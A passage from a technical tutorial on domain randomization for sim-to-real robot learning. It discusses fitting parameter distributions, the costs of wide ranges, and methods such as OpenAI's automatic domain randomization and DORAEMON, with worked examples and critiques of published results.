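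- The designer knows bounds for the parameters in advance.
- Next states have a bounded probability density that changes continuously with the parameters. An ordinary physics engine gives one next state with certainty, so someone would have to add noise to it.
- Every recorded transition has at least some minimum probability under every candidate distribution.
- The recordings are informative enough that only a distribution concentrated entirely on $\xi^*$ reproduces the observed behavior.
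- The transitions are independent samples from one fixed process.

Under these assumptions, their first theorem shows that the fitted pair $(m, \Sigma)$ converges in probability to $(\xi^*, 0)$ as the number of transitions grows. This means that for any distance the designer picks, the probability that the fit is further than that from $(\xi^*, 0)$ falls towards zero. The second theorem also assumes a limit on how quickly the log-likelihood can change with $m$ and $\Sigma$, and shows that the fit then converges with probability 1. Neither theorem gives the number of transitions needed.

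The proof compares the real distribution of next states with the one predicted by the fitted mixture. With unlimited data, the average log-likelihood equals a constant minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a measure of difference that is zero only when they match. Since the recordings are informative, the distributions match only at $(\xi^*, 0)$. Fickinger and colleagues then show that the average over a finite dataset approaches this limit for all candidates at once, so the candidate that maximizes it must approach $(\xi^*, 0)$.

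The zero in $(\xi^*, 0)$ means that the method stops randomizing once it has enough data. This is right for a motor with fixed damping and a simulator that can reproduce it exactly, but not for a robot that will work on many floors, because no single $\xi^*$ describes them all.

If several distributions explain the recordings equally well, the fit approaches that set of distributions but may end up anywhere in it. For example, the distance the puck slides after launch, $v^2/(2g\mu)$, doesn't depend on its mass. Every mass therefore fits recordings of sliding pucks equally well, and the optimizer could return a narrow distribution around a completely wrong mass. Unless the recorded motion depends on a parameter, a narrow fitted range isn't evidence that the parameter is known.

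Fickinger and colleagues also consider real systems that no simulator setting reproduces. They bound the policy's shortfall in the real world by its shortfall in the fitted model plus $4H^2\Delta$, although their proof supports the smaller term $2H^2\Delta$. $H$ is the number of steps, and $\Delta$ is the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the real and fitted probabilities of the next state, on a scale from 0 to 1. For an episode of 100 steps with a reward of at most 1 per step, even the smaller term exceeds the highest possible return unless $\Delta$ is below 0.005. Simulating a contact wrongly in a single state could push $\Delta$ above that limit, so the bound is unlikely to give a useful guarantee for a real robot.

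### Choosing ranges by real-world return

A close match between simulated and real trajectories is only a proxy for a policy that works, as Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, argue. They propose to choose the distribution by its effect on the finished policy:

$$\max_\phi\; J_{\text{real}}\big(\theta^*(\phi)\big), \qquad \theta^*(\phi) = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p_\phi}\left[J(\theta, \xi)\right].$$

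The second expression is ordinary domain randomization with a fixed distribution. The first is a search over distributions, which scores each one by the real-world return of the policy trained on it. The search needs no real data beyond that return, but every candidate distribution requires a complete training run and a test on the target system.

Vuong and colleagues used the cross-entropy method for the outer search. The method usually draws a batch of candidates, tests them all, and centres the next batch on the best performers. With ten rounds of 20 candidates, a designer would have to train 200 policies and test each one on the robot.

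Vuong and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated walking robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker, using a second simulator in place of the real world. The search adjusted a mean and a variance for each of 9 parameters on Hopper and 15 on Walker. Over five repetitions, policies trained on the optimized distributions scored on average 102% higher on Hopper and 80% higher on Walker than policies trained on the initial ones. The smallest gains were 28% on Hopper and 19% on Walker.

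The initial distributions were crude, with a variance of 1 for every parameter, whether it was a mass, a damping coefficient or gravity. The results therefore show that the choice of distribution matters a lot, but not that the search would choose better than an experienced engineer. Tests on a real robot would also be slower and noisier.

BayRn, a method by Muratore and colleagues, replaces the cross-entropy method with Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model of the results so far and uses it to pick the next candidate. This usually reduces the number of trials. They compared BayRn with two baselines on two real robot tasks. They also explain that the score should come from the real system because a search that maximizes return in simulation can select worlds in which the task is easier.

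A distribution chosen this way is not an estimate of the real parameters. In the one-push puck task, training with friction fixed at 0.4 or randomized from 0.3 to 0.55 produces a push of strength 0.40, and a range of 0.2 to 1.0 produces almost the same push. On a real floor with friction 0.4, all three policies stop the puck within 1 cm of the target and earn practically the same return, so the search could select any of the three distributions. A designer who later reads "0.2 to 1.0" therefore can't conclude that anyone measured floors across that range, or that the policy works on them.

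### What engineers still randomize after measuring the motors

In *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, Yamamori, Ishihara and colleagues (2026) make the motor behave like the simulator instead of fitting the simulator to the motor. In their simulator, every joint responds to commands like an ideal spring with a damper. On the real robot, a fast controller at each joint calculates how that ideal joint would move and drives the motor to match that motion. The controller also estimates unexpected torques, such as friction in the gears, and cancels them.

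This still requires some measurement. Yamamori and colleagues estimated each motor type's torque per ampere, inertia and damping by fitting the motion of a freely swinging pendulum. A rough fit is enough because the controller corrects the remaining error while the robot runs. The controller should therefore also compensate for some later wear, which a range fitted on one day can't account for, as long as the motor has enough torque and speed to follow the ideal response.

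In a test, a seven-jointed arm traced a figure of eight. The tip of the arm strayed from its simulated path by an average of 37 mm with the motors' factory controller and 1.3 mm with the new controller.

Even so, Yamamori and colleagues randomized many parameters when training policies for their other robots. The table gives most of the ranges for a wheeled robot that reaches with its arm. Yamamori and colleagues say the range for the mass at the tip accounts for variation in payload; I inferred the other reasons from the set-up.

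| Parameter | Range | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|
| Joint friction | 0.9 to 1.1 × nominal | Uncertainty left after measurement |
| Joint armature | 0.9 to 1.1 × nominal | Uncertainty left after measurement |
| Mass at the tip of the arm | 0.5 to 3 × nominal | Different payloads |
| Outside force on the arm | −5 to 5 N | Bumps and other disturbances |
| Joint stiffness | 0.3 to 3 × nominal | Unclear |

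The ranges for joint friction and armature are narrow, and better measurements could narrow them further. Measuring the robot can't narrow the payload range, because the payload's mass depends on what someone asks the robot to carry.

The stiffness range is harder to explain, because the controller is meant to give every joint the same known stiffness. The humanoid's stiffness range is 80 to 500, with no unit given, but the paper's controller settings list a simulated stiffness of 50 N·m/rad for the same motor. If the units are the same, the robot's intended stiffness lies outside its training range.

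## What wider ranges cost

The easy response to uncertain measurements is to widen the range, which makes it more likely to include the real robot. But widening has two drawbacks, each with a different remedy. A policy that can't tell which part of the range it is in has to behave cautiously in all of it. Training also has to spread the same amount of practice over more kinds of simulated worlds.

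### Cautious compromises

The puck policy did worse on an average floor after its friction range widened, and a wider range can also make a robot drive more slowly. Suppose a delivery robot must always be able to stop within a distance $d$ of 1 m, but can't sense friction before it brakes. On a floor with friction coefficient $\mu$, the highest speed from which it can stop in time is $\sqrt{2\mu g d}$. If the penalty for overshooting is large enough, the best policy drives on every floor at the highest speed that is safe on the most slippery floor in its range.

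The table assumes a nominal friction of 0.8. (The nominal value of a parameter is the designer's best single estimate.)

| Lower end of the friction range | Speed on every floor | Speed lost on the nominal floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (no randomization) | 4.0 m/s | 0 |
| 0.6 | 3.4 m/s | 13% |
| 0.4 | 2.8 m/s | 29% |
| 0.2 | 2.0 m/s | 50% |

Raising the upper end of the range doesn't reduce performance here, because extra grip never makes the robot stop later. A designer can often tell which end reduces performance when extended by asking which extreme requires more conservative actions.

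Some compromises do not reduce performance at the nominal value. If the right action is proportional to the parameter and errors in both directions are equally bad, the best single action for a range centred on the nominal value is the nominal action. Errors in robot tasks are rarely this symmetric, since falling over is much worse than walking a little too slowly.

### More worlds, same practice

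The second drawback is that wider ranges make learning harder, even if the delivery robot has a perfect friction sensor. The robot would no longer have to compromise on one speed for all floors, but it would have to learn the right speed for each floor from the same number of episodes. Rewards also become harder to interpret, because a good return may come from a good action or from an easy floor.

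A policy gets less practice under any particular conditions as the number of randomized parameters grows, and the drop is rapid. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) randomized five parameters: mass, damping, actuator strength, friction and the length of the robot's links. Its narrowest range for mass runs from 0.85 to 1.15 times nominal and its widest from 0.5 to 1.8, which is about four times as wide. But if the simulator draws all five parameters from their widest ranges, only about one simulated world in 600 has all five within the narrowest ranges. The policy also learns something useful about those worlds from similar ones, so it loses less practice than this ratio suggests.

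*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, a set of lecture notes, describes how to make learning easier by giving the simulator's true parameter values to the critic, a second network that many algorithms train to predict the return. The critic can use these values because it is not needed when the policy runs on the robot. They help it distinguish the effect of a good action on the return from the effect of an easy floor.

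Two extra training runs can help a designer find out why a wider range lowered performance at the nominal values. If training for much longer restores performance, the original run was too short for the range. If giving the policy the true parameter values restores it, as with the sorting robot, the policy had learned a compromise because it lacked the information to adapt to each set of values.

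### Narrow, reference and wide ranges on a humanoid

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) compares three sets of ranges for TOCABI, a 1.8 m humanoid weighing about 100 kg. The paper is mainly about an alternative to domain randomization, but the researchers first had to choose good ranges for the conventional policy they would compare it with. The table's last row gives the root-mean-square difference between commanded and actual forward speed.

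| | Narrow | Reference | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction, link mass, joint armature (× default) | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| Joint damping (N·m·s/rad) | 0 to 1.5 | 0 to 2.9 | 0 to 4.0 |
| Motor constant | ±10% | ±20% | ±30% |
| Delay | 0 to 5 ms | 0 to 10 ms | 0 to 15 ms |
| Forward-speed error | 0.345 m/s | 0.201 m/s | 0.265 m/s |

The errors appear to come from simulation. The reference figure is the same as one Cha and colleagues report for a simulated test with nominal parameters and a commanded speed of 0.8 m/s. They don't say where they measured the other two, but presumably they used the same test.

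The wide ranges raised the error by about a third compared with the reference ranges, even though the policies had memory. Cha and colleagues attribute losses of this kind to conservative behavior. Sideways speed and turning hardly differed between the three sets, so a designer who had measured only those would have concluded that wide ranges did not reduce performance.

The policy trained on the narrow ranges did worst, even though the test used nominal parameters. Neither drawback of wider ranges explains this. The likely reason is that the policies were trained in Isaac Gym but tested in MuJoCo. The two simulators compute contacts differently, so a robot with the same nominal parameters moves slightly differently in each. The narrow-range policy may not have been robust enough to handle the difference. If so, it might have done best in a test in Isaac Gym.

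This evidence doesn't justify copying the reference ranges to another robot. Cha and colleagues had already adjusted them to balance robustness against accuracy on TOCABI, and they changed nearly all the ranges together, so the results don't show which one mattered.

The measurements also vary between tests. In another nominal test with a command of 0.8 m/s, the conventional policy averaged 0.42 m/s. An average shortfall of 0.38 m/s can't produce a root-mean-square error of 0.201 m/s, so the two tests must have differed in a way the paper doesn't explain. This discrepancy is larger than the gap between the narrow and reference ranges.

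### Four levels of coverage

Hamed and colleagues ran a broader comparison on 18 simulated control tasks with three learning algorithms. Besides PPO, they used SAC, which learns from a large store of past experience, and TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned model of the environment. They trained each algorithm without randomization and at four levels of coverage, which they call narrow, moderate, broad and extensive.

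They then tested the policies in two fixed sets of 15 simulated worlds. In the nominal-centred set, all five parameters lie within the narrow training ranges. In the shifted set, all five lie outside the narrow ranges but within the broad ranges. For example, the mass in the shifted set is 0.70 to 0.85 or 1.15 to 1.30 times nominal.

Wider coverage did not steadily improve the results in either set. In the nominal-centred worlds, narrow randomization often beat no randomization, but widening the range could reduce the gain. Even in the shifted worlds, all of which fall within the broad and extensive ranges, policies trained on those ranges did not consistently beat policies trained on narrow or moderate ones. In a task where a simulated finger spins an object, narrow randomization worked well for all three algorithms in shifted worlds that those policies had not trained on. The best level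 of randomization depended on both the task and the algorithm, and no algorithm had a consistent advantage.

Part of the explanation may be that the wider schemes rarely produce worlds like those in the tests. The table gives the share of training worlds in which all five parameters fall within the test ranges, calculated from the ranges Hamed and colleagues list.

| Training level | Range for mass (× nominal) | Worlds like the nominal-centred tests | Worlds like the shifted tests |
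|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.85 to 1.15 | 100% | 0 |
| Moderate | 0.80 to 1.20 | 15% | 0.2% |
| Broad | 0.70 to 1.30 | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| Extensive | 0.50 to 1.80 | 0.16% | 0.19% |

Extensive training includes every test world, but about 99.6% of its episodes are in worlds unlike either set. Hamed and colleagues explain their results in a similar way, saying that broader randomization makes learning harder and leaves less experience for any one region. They didn't test this explanation by training longer or giving the policies the true parameters, so their results can't separate the two effects.

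They also selected the best training run at each level. If wide ranges make more runs fail, this selection hides the failures, and a designer who can train only once or twice can expect wide ranges to hurt performance more than the results suggest. They ran every test in simulation and did not use a second simulator to stand in for reality.

### The case for wide ranges

Some teams have had good results with wide ranges. OpenAI's most widely randomized cube policies transferred best to the real hand. Jenelten and colleagues, who worked on the bicycle robot, randomized far fewer parameters than an earlier project with the same robot, but used wider ranges for the ones they kept. They found this approach easier to tune and quicker to refine.

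Randomizing fewer parameters over wider ranges can still produce a smaller set of simulated worlds. Doubling ten ranges makes the space of possible combinations 1,024 times larger, while tripling three makes it only 27 times larger. Each parameter left fixed is also one less range to adjust, but the policy may come to rely on the fixed value. Jenelten and colleagues checked at least one such case and found that randomizing the actuator gains brought no clear benefit on the real robot.

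One of the ranges even made learning easier. The simulator started each episode with the bicycle at a random forward speed of up to 2 m/s, so some episodes began with it already rolling, and the policy learned stable forward motion almost immediately. Varying the starting conditions can reduce the training a policy needs by putting it in useful situations that it would rarely reach by itself.

Whether randomization helped the bicycle also depended on the test. Jenelten and colleagues trained one policy with randomization and one without, then ran 4,000 simulated robots at each of five difficulty levels with all randomization off. The randomized policy was slightly faster on average, but on the hardest trails 22% of its robots failed, compared with 12% for the other policy. Each figure comes from a single trained policy, so some of the gap may be luck.

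On the real bicycle, policies trained without randomization vibrated strongly and fell immediately. Losing ten percentage points of simulated survival is acceptable if it lets the robot ride at all. But the comparison removed sensor noise together with the parameter ranges, and training without noise typically causes vibration, so the result doesn't show that the friction or mass range justified its share of the loss.

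Jenelten and colleagues slightly widened the randomization ranges before the last of their four test days on the trail. The distance the robot covered before falling did not differ significantly from the previous test day, about three weeks earlier. This is weak evidence because other settings may also have changed in between, but it gives no sign that the small widening did harm.

In *GzDRL* (2026), Haridevan, Kang and Shan give a simpler example, a simulated drone that balances an inverted pendulum. They trained one policy with fixed parameters and another with the drone's mass, inertia and motor response times varied by up to 10% in either direction. The randomized policy scored lower during training (398 against 428) but higher in 1,000 test episodes with randomized parameters (643 against 440). Test scores varied widely between episodes.

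Each policy's training score comes from its own worlds, and the randomized policy's worlds were more varied. The 7% difference in training scores therefore doesn't measure how much performance a policy loses by being robust. To measure that loss, Haridevan and colleagues would have had to run both policies on the same nominal drone.

### What could reconcile the findings

Whether a wider range helps probably depends most on how much the real robot differs from its nominal model. If the delivery robot's floor has a friction of 0.8, a policy trained only at 0.8 can safely drive at 4.0 m/s, and driving slower wastes time. If the friction is 0.4, that policy needs 2 m to stop, and the cautious policy looks better. Similarly, the bicycle policy trained without randomization did better in a simulation with exact nominal parameters, but it was useless on the real bicycle because the bicycle differed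 too much from its model.

Memory can reduce the first drawback, as it did for the puck policy with a test push. The delivery robot could brake gently at the start of each trip and choose its speed based on how quickly it slows down. Memory may also be one reason OpenAI's cube policies did well with wide ranges. TOCABI's policies had memory too but still did worse with the wide ranges, so a designer should measure the benefit of memory instead of assuming it.

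Even a policy without memory loses little performance from training on a wide range when the best action hardly depends on the parameter, as was probably the case with friction for the bicycle.

The second drawback depends on how much compute a team has. TOCABI trained for about a billion control steps, which at 125 steps per second is about three months of walking. OpenAI's block-turning policy had roughly 400 times as much practice, and in the cube project, wider ranges came with longer training. A small team that copies the ranges without comparable compute probably won't get the same result.

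A gradual curriculum, which starts with easy conditions and adds harder ones as the policy improves, can help the policy learn more from that budget. A humanoid that starts with extreme friction, mass and delay may fall so often that it learns little from any episode. If it first learns to walk near the nominal values, it has a working gait to adapt to harder conditions. The lecture notes recommend keeping some earlier cases in the mix, since a policy can otherwise forget them. But a curriculum can't supply missing information, so a delivery robot that can't sense friction still ends up driving at the speed for the worst floor, however gradually the friction range widens.

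### Finding the limit for one range

Published ranges can suggest where to start, but the right width depends on the robot, the task and the training budget. A designer can look for it by widening one range at a time:

1. Decide how much performance the task can afford to lose at the nominal values, before seeing any results.
2. Build a fixed set of held-out test worlds that covers the conditions the robot may meet. Keep it the same for every policy.
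3. Train policies with several widths of one range, leaving the other ranges and the training budget unchanged. Use several random seeds per width and record all the runs, including the failures.
4. Test every policy at the nominal values and in the held-out worlds, and plot both results against the width. Repeat the nominal test in a second simulator if possible, since TOCABI's narrow ranges might have looked harmless without one.
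5. Stop widening when the loss at nominal exceeds the limit from the first step, or earlier if the held-out results no longer improve.

With five parameters, four widths and three seeds, this takes 60 training runs. Testing every combination of widths would take 3,072. Varying one range at a time can miss interactions, because five ranges that each lower nominal performance by 4% alone may lower it far more together. The designer therefore needs a final set of runs with all the chosen ranges. If the total loss is too large, the designer can use the plots to find the range to narrow first, which is the one that lowers nominal performance the most for the least improvement in the held-out worlds.

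Suppose the delivery robot has to reach at least 3 m/s on its nominal floor. The stopping distance formula then limits the friction range to values above about 0.46. If the building also has floors with a friction of 0.3, no range meets both requirements, because a policy that can stop on those floors can't drive faster than about 2.4 m/s anywhere. More training won't change this, so the designer has to give the robot a way to estimate friction, accept a lower speed, or keep the robot off the slippery floors.

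## Letting training widen the ranges

Testing four widths for each of five ranges takes 60 training runs, and many robots have far more than five uncertain parameters. OpenAI's automatic domain randomization (ADR) adjusts all the ranges during a single run. Training starts in one simulated world, and a program widens each range whenever the policy does well enough at the edge of that range.

### How ADR moves a boundary

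For their policies, Akkaya and colleagues started the lower and upper boundaries of each range at the simulator's calibrated value, so every range began with zero width.

In about half of the training episodes, the simulator draws every parameter from its current range, as in ordinary domain randomization. The other half double as tests:

1. The program picks one parameter at random, then picks its lower or upper boundary with equal probability.
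2. It sets the parameter to exactly that boundary and draws all the others from their current ranges.
3. The policy attempts the task, and the program adds its score to a list for that boundary. For the robot hand, the score is the number of goals reached in a row. An episode ends after 50 goals, a drop or a time limit.
4. When the list holds $m = 240$ scores, the program averages them and empties the list.
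5. If the average is at least 20, the boundary moves outward by one step. If it is 10 or less, the boundary moves inward by one step. Otherwise it stays where it is.

Moving a boundary outward means raising an upper boundary or lowering a lower one. The paper's pseudocode uses a plus sign for both, so a programmer who copied it literally would raise lower boundaries whenever the policy did well.

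To set the cube size, for example, ADR adjusts an internal number $\lambda$, and the simulator computes the size as $57\,e^{0.15\lambda}$ mm. One step changes $\lambda$ by 0.02 and the size by 0.3%, or about 0.17 mm. The scores in this table are invented.

| Update | Boundary tested | Average score | Move | Range afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 57.00 to 57.00 mm |
| 1 | Upper | 24 | Up | 57.00 to 57.17 mm |
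| 2 | Lower | 22 | Down | 56.83 to 57.17 mm |
| 3 | Upper | 15 | None | 56.83 to 57.17 mm |
| 4 | Upper | 21 | Up | 56.83 to 57.34 mm |
| 5 | Lower | 9 | Up | 57.00 to 57.34 mm |

Between the third and fourth updates, the policy improves enough to pass a test it had not passed before. At the fifth update, the range shrinks. A cube 0.17 mm smaller is hardly any harder to hold, so a drop in score here would more likely come from the other parameters, whose ranges have also been widening and affect every boundary's score.

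With these settings, each boundary needed about 50 net moves, and therefore at least 12,000 test episodes, to reach OpenAI's final range of 49 to 66 mm.

Under the upper threshold, a range can widen past a value at which the policy usually fails. If the hand drops the cube immediately in 60% of the tests and reaches all 50 goals in the rest, it averages exactly 20 goals, which is enough to widen the range.

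ADR also works for vision networks, with a different score. Akkaya and colleagues measured the share of simulated images on which every orientation estimate was within 5 degrees of the truth and every position estimate was within 5 mm. A boundary moved outward if the share was above 70% and inward if it was below 30%.

### ADR entropy

To compare whole sets of ranges, Akkaya and colleagues use a measure called ADR entropy:

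$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\ln\left(\phi_i^H - \phi_i^L\right).$$

Here $d$ is the number of parameters, and $\phi_i^L$ and $\phi_i^H$ are the lower and upper bounds of range $i$. ADR entropy is the average logarithm of the range widths, measured in nats per dimension, and $e^{\mathcal{H}}$ is the geometric mean of the widths. Two ranges with widths of 2 and 0.5 have an entropy of 0, the same as two ranges with a width of 1, so you can't tell from the entropy which parameters have the wide ranges.

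The widths are also in internal units, which don't always convert to physical units in the same way. In the cube project, the simulator multiplies the default sliding friction by $e^{\lambda}$, so doubling the width of $\lambda$ from 1 to 2 raises the ratio of the highest friction to the lowest from 2.7 to 7.4.

### Turning a block

Akkaya and colleagues first tested ADR on the block-turning task. One policy trained on the ranges OpenAI set by hand in 2018. The first three ADR policies in the table are snapshots of a single training run, and the last two come from longer runs with more computing power. Each policy made 10 attempts on the real hand, each capped at 50 successes. The ± figures are standard errors.

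| Ranges | Training time | ADR entropy | Mean successes, simulated | Mean successes, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 13.8 days | at most −0.348 | 42.5 | 2.7 ± 1.1 |
| ADR, small | 0.6 days | −0.881 | 21.0 | 1.4 ± 0.9 |
| ADR, medium | 4.4 days | −0.135 | 34.4 | 3.2 ± 1.2 |
| ADR, large | 13.8 days | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 ± 3.6 |
| ADR, XL | Not stated | 0.305 | 45.0 | 16.0 ± 4.0 |
| ADR, XXL | Not stated | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 ± 6.4 |

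The manual ranges have no ADR entropy because ADR did not produce them. To get a comparable figure, Akkaya and colleagues froze the finished policy and let ADR widen the ranges until they settled. The result measures how much variation the policy could handle, which is presumably at least as much as it had trained on, so they treat it as an upper bound on the manual ranges' entropy.

The XXL ranges exceed that bound by 0.741 nats per dimension, so their geometric mean width was at least $e^{0.741}$, or about 2.1, times that of the manual policy's ranges. For a parameter that follows the friction formula, a range of average width would span a factor of 2.0 under the manual policy and 4.4 under the XXL policy.

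The fair comparison is between the manual policy and the large ADR policy, because both had the same training time, computing power, network and training settings. The ADR policy averaged 13.3 successes on the real hand, and the manual policy averaged 2.7. Luck in the ten attempts is unlikely to explain a gap this large, but luck in training is harder to rule out with only one run of each kind.

The manual policy scored slightly higher, 42.5 to 40.5, in the simulated test, which used the manual ranges, so here too simulated scores were a poor predictor of performance on the real hand.

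The manual ranges were also out of date. OpenAI had tuned them over several months for its 2018 equipment, on which the original policy averaged 18.8 successes, and did not retune them after changing the hand and the simulator. The comparison therefore shows that ADR beat old manual ranges without months of tuning, but not that it beats ranges newly tuned by an engineer for the same robot.

The XXL policy did best, reaching the limit of 50 in four of its ten attempts, but its wider ranges are only one possible reason. They were about 9% wider than the XL ranges on average, while the mean on the real hand doubled from 16 to 32. More training and luck probably account for much of that difference. The first three ADR policies came from a single run, but its ranges widened as training continued, so their results can't separate the effect of width from that of training time either.

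### Solving the Rubik's cube

Akkaya and colleagues started each attempt with a solved cube and had the hand scramble it. Scrambling is as hard for the hand as solving, because software works out the moves in both cases. The fixed scramble required 26 quarter turns of a face and 17 flips of the whole cube, or 43 successes in total, and half a scramble required 22.

The cameras always supplied the cube's position and orientation. In most tests, sensors inside the cube measured how far each face had turned. In the test in the last row of the table, a vision network estimated the face angles as well.

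| Ranges | Face angles from | ADR entropy | Mean successes | Half a scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Sensors | at most −0.569 | 1.8 ± 0.4 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR | Sensors | −0.084 | 3.8 ± 1.0 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, XL | Sensors | 0.467 | 17.8 ± 4.2 | 30% | 10% |
| ADR, XXL | Sensors | 0.479 | 26.8 ± 4.9 | 60% | 20% |
| ADR, XXL | Cameras | 0.479 | 12.8 ± 3.4 | 20% | 0% |

The first two policies trained for two weeks each, with equal computing power. ADR roughly doubled the average, but neither policy managed half a scramble. The policies that did had trained for months on about four times the hardware, while OpenAI changed the network, the simulator and ADR itself. Training on the cube used about 13,000 years of simulated experience in total. ADR kept giving the policies harder simulations to train on, but the results can't show how well the policies would have done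 with the same effort and fixed ranges.

The percentages are coarse because each policy had ten attempts. One of the XXL policy's attempts with sensors ended after 42 successes, one short of a full scramble, and another after 21, one short of half a scramble.

ADR made less difference to the cube's vision network. After about 75 hours of training with each kind of range, the orientation error on real images was 7.81 degrees with manual ranges and 7.48 with ADR. On simulated images, the ADR network's error was more than twice that of the manual-range network (15.76 degrees against 6.52), which Akkaya and colleagues attribute to the harder images that ADR generates. The manual-range network has the same errors as the randomized network in the comparison with and without randomization, so that comparison appears to show the benefit of manual ranges rather than ADR.

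### Whether widening has to be gradual

ADR produces both a set of ranges and a schedule for reaching them. To find out whether the schedule matters, Akkaya and colleagues took the final ranges of the small, medium, large and XL block policies and trained a new policy on each set, with the ranges fixed from the start. They compared these four with a policy trained by ADR for the same length of time, testing all five in simulation on the manual ranges.

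The ADR policy reached a high score much sooner than the others, and training took longer with wider fixed ranges. Akkaya and colleagues suspect that a sufficiently hard task with sufficiently wide ranges would be impossible to learn from scratch.

This is good evidence that gradual widening saves training time. It is weaker evidence about the final policy, since none of these policies ran on the real hand. The experiment also doesn't show that ADR's tests are necessary, because a fixed schedule that widened every range by the same amount each day would also be gradual, and Akkaya and colleagues did not try one.

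### What the designer still chooses

ADR replaces a pair of end points for every parameter with a few settings for the whole scheme. Akkaya and colleagues say that it removes the need to tune the randomization by hand, but people still have to make several decisions.

ADR can only widen ranges for effects that the simulator includes. Akkaya and colleagues acknowledge this and add a partial remedy. At the start of each episode, they create a small network with random weights that interferes with the hand's commands and pushes on the cube. ADR controls how strong this interference can be. Like the random forces in the 2018 project, the network adds variety but may not resemble the effects that the simulator leaves out.

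ADR starts from a single simulated environment, and the policy has to learn the task there before any range can widen. If the calibrated friction is far from the real friction, the range has to widen a long way to include the real value, and it may stop widening before it gets there.

One step changes the cube's size by 0.3% and its sliding friction by 2% because the designer chose a different formula for each. The internal numbers have a limit of 4. At that limit, the friction would be about 55 times its default.

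A designer who raises the upper score threshold from 20 to 40 will get narrower ranges in which the policy is more reliable. The thresholds determine how well a policy must perform in a simulated world to count as handling it, so they deserve as much attention as the end points of a manual range.

**Independence.** ADR draws every parameter separately, and each test holds only one of them at its boundary. It can therefore include combinations that the policy can't handle. Suppose an object can be heavier than usual by an amount $a$ and more slippery by an amount $b$, on scales where the hand reaches all 50 goals if $a + b \le 1$ and drops the object at once otherwise. Both ranges run from 0 to $w$. When ADR tests the heaviest object, the hand succeeds only if $b$ is at most $1 - w$, so once $w$ is above one half, the average score is

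$$50 \times \frac{1-w}{w}.$$

This falls to 20 when $w$ is about 0.71, and the ranges stop widening. At that point, the hand drops the object in 18% of the simulated worlds, including every world near the corner where the object is both heaviest and most slippery. Both ranges have passed their tests, and a list of the final ranges would not show these failures.

### Ranges that show what the policy can do

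ADR stops widening a range when the policy starts to perform poorly, so the final range depends on the policy's ability. The algorithm uses no information about the conditions the robot will meet.

Some ranges therefore become much wider than the robot needs, such as the cube project's gravity range of 6 to 14 m/s². The extra variety may have helped the policy learn to adapt, but the range doesn't mean that OpenAI was uncertain about gravity.

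A range that ends up too narrow is a bigger concern. Suppose a delivery robot will work in a building whose floors have friction coefficients from 0.3 to 0.8, and ADR finishes with a range of 0.42 to 1.5. This range is more than twice as wide as the building's and raises the ADR entropy, but the robot has never trained on the slipperiest floors. The designer will notice this only by comparing the final range with measurements of the building.

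A designer can compare the final range with the measured one at each boundary. If the final range extends further, the designer can cap it and use the training time elsewhere. If it falls short, the policy isn't ready for all of the building's floors.

### DORAEMON: maximizing entropy directly

ADR widens the ranges by a rule of thumb, and higher entropy is a by-product. Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, make entropy the objective. Their method, DORAEMON, looks for the most varied distribution over worlds in which the policy still succeeds often enough:

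$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathcal{H}(p_\phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G(\theta, \phi) \ge \alpha, \quad D_{KL}\left(p_\phi \,\|\, p_{\text{old}}\right) \le \epsilon.$$

$G(\theta,\phi)$ is the probability that policy $\theta$ succeeds in a world drawn from $p_\phi$. The designer sets its minimum allowed value, $\alpha$, and defines success as a yes-or-no outcome, such as bringing a box within a certain distance of its target. The second constraint uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to limit how much the distribution can change in one update. Between updates, the policy trains as usual.

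Tiboni and colleagues object that ADR holds a parameter at a boundary in half of its episodes. This would seriously distort training if there were only one parameter, because half of all training would take place at the two extremes, but with 50 parameters, each is held at a boundary in only 1% of episodes. Tiboni and colleagues also say that ADR needs more simulated experience. For OpenAI's policies, the extra experience needed is smaller than this suggests, because they also learned from the test episodes.

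DORAEMON has no separate tests. It estimates the success rate under a new distribution by reweighting episodes that the policy has already completed. Suppose half of the recent episodes had friction near the middle of the range, where the policy succeeded 90% of the time, and half had friction near the ends, where it succeeded 50% of the time. The current success rate is 70%. A candidate distribution would take 70% of its draws from near the ends and 30% from the middle. DORAEMON gives each episode near the ends a weight of 1.4 and each one in the middle a weight of 0.6, which produces an estimate of

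$$0.7 \times 50\% + 0.3 \times 90\% = 62\%.$$

If $\alpha$ is 60%, the candidate is acceptable.

The estimate can be too high, particularly if few episodes used the values that are more likely under the new distribution. If the success rate then turns out to be below $\alpha$, DORAEMON temporarily stops maximizing entropy and picks the nearby distribution with the highest estimated success rate. Tiboni and colleagues found this step crucial for the policy to recover.

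Reweighting gives no information about values that never occurred. In their experiments, Tiboni and colleagues therefore use beta distributions, which can concentrate near one value or spread evenly over a bounded interval. DORAEMON starts with concentrated distributions and spreads them out. The designer still has to set the ends of each interval, and the support in principle stays the same throughout training, although the policy trains on far more varied values at the end than at the beginning.

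Like ADR, DORAEMON constrains average performance. With $\alpha$ at 80%, the policy can fail every time in a fifth of its simulated worlds and still meet the constraint. Since the objective counts only the total entropy, the optimizer should also favor varying the parameters that reduce success the least. For the delivery robot, it might spread out the payload and leave friction concentrated around one value, even if friction matters more in the building.

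Tiboni and colleagues report that DORAEMON solved standard simulated tasks across a wider range of dynamics than the earlier methods they tested. It also transferred to a real seven-jointed arm, which pushed a box whose weight, centre of mass and contact properties were unknown.

### HORIZON: undoing a failed expansion

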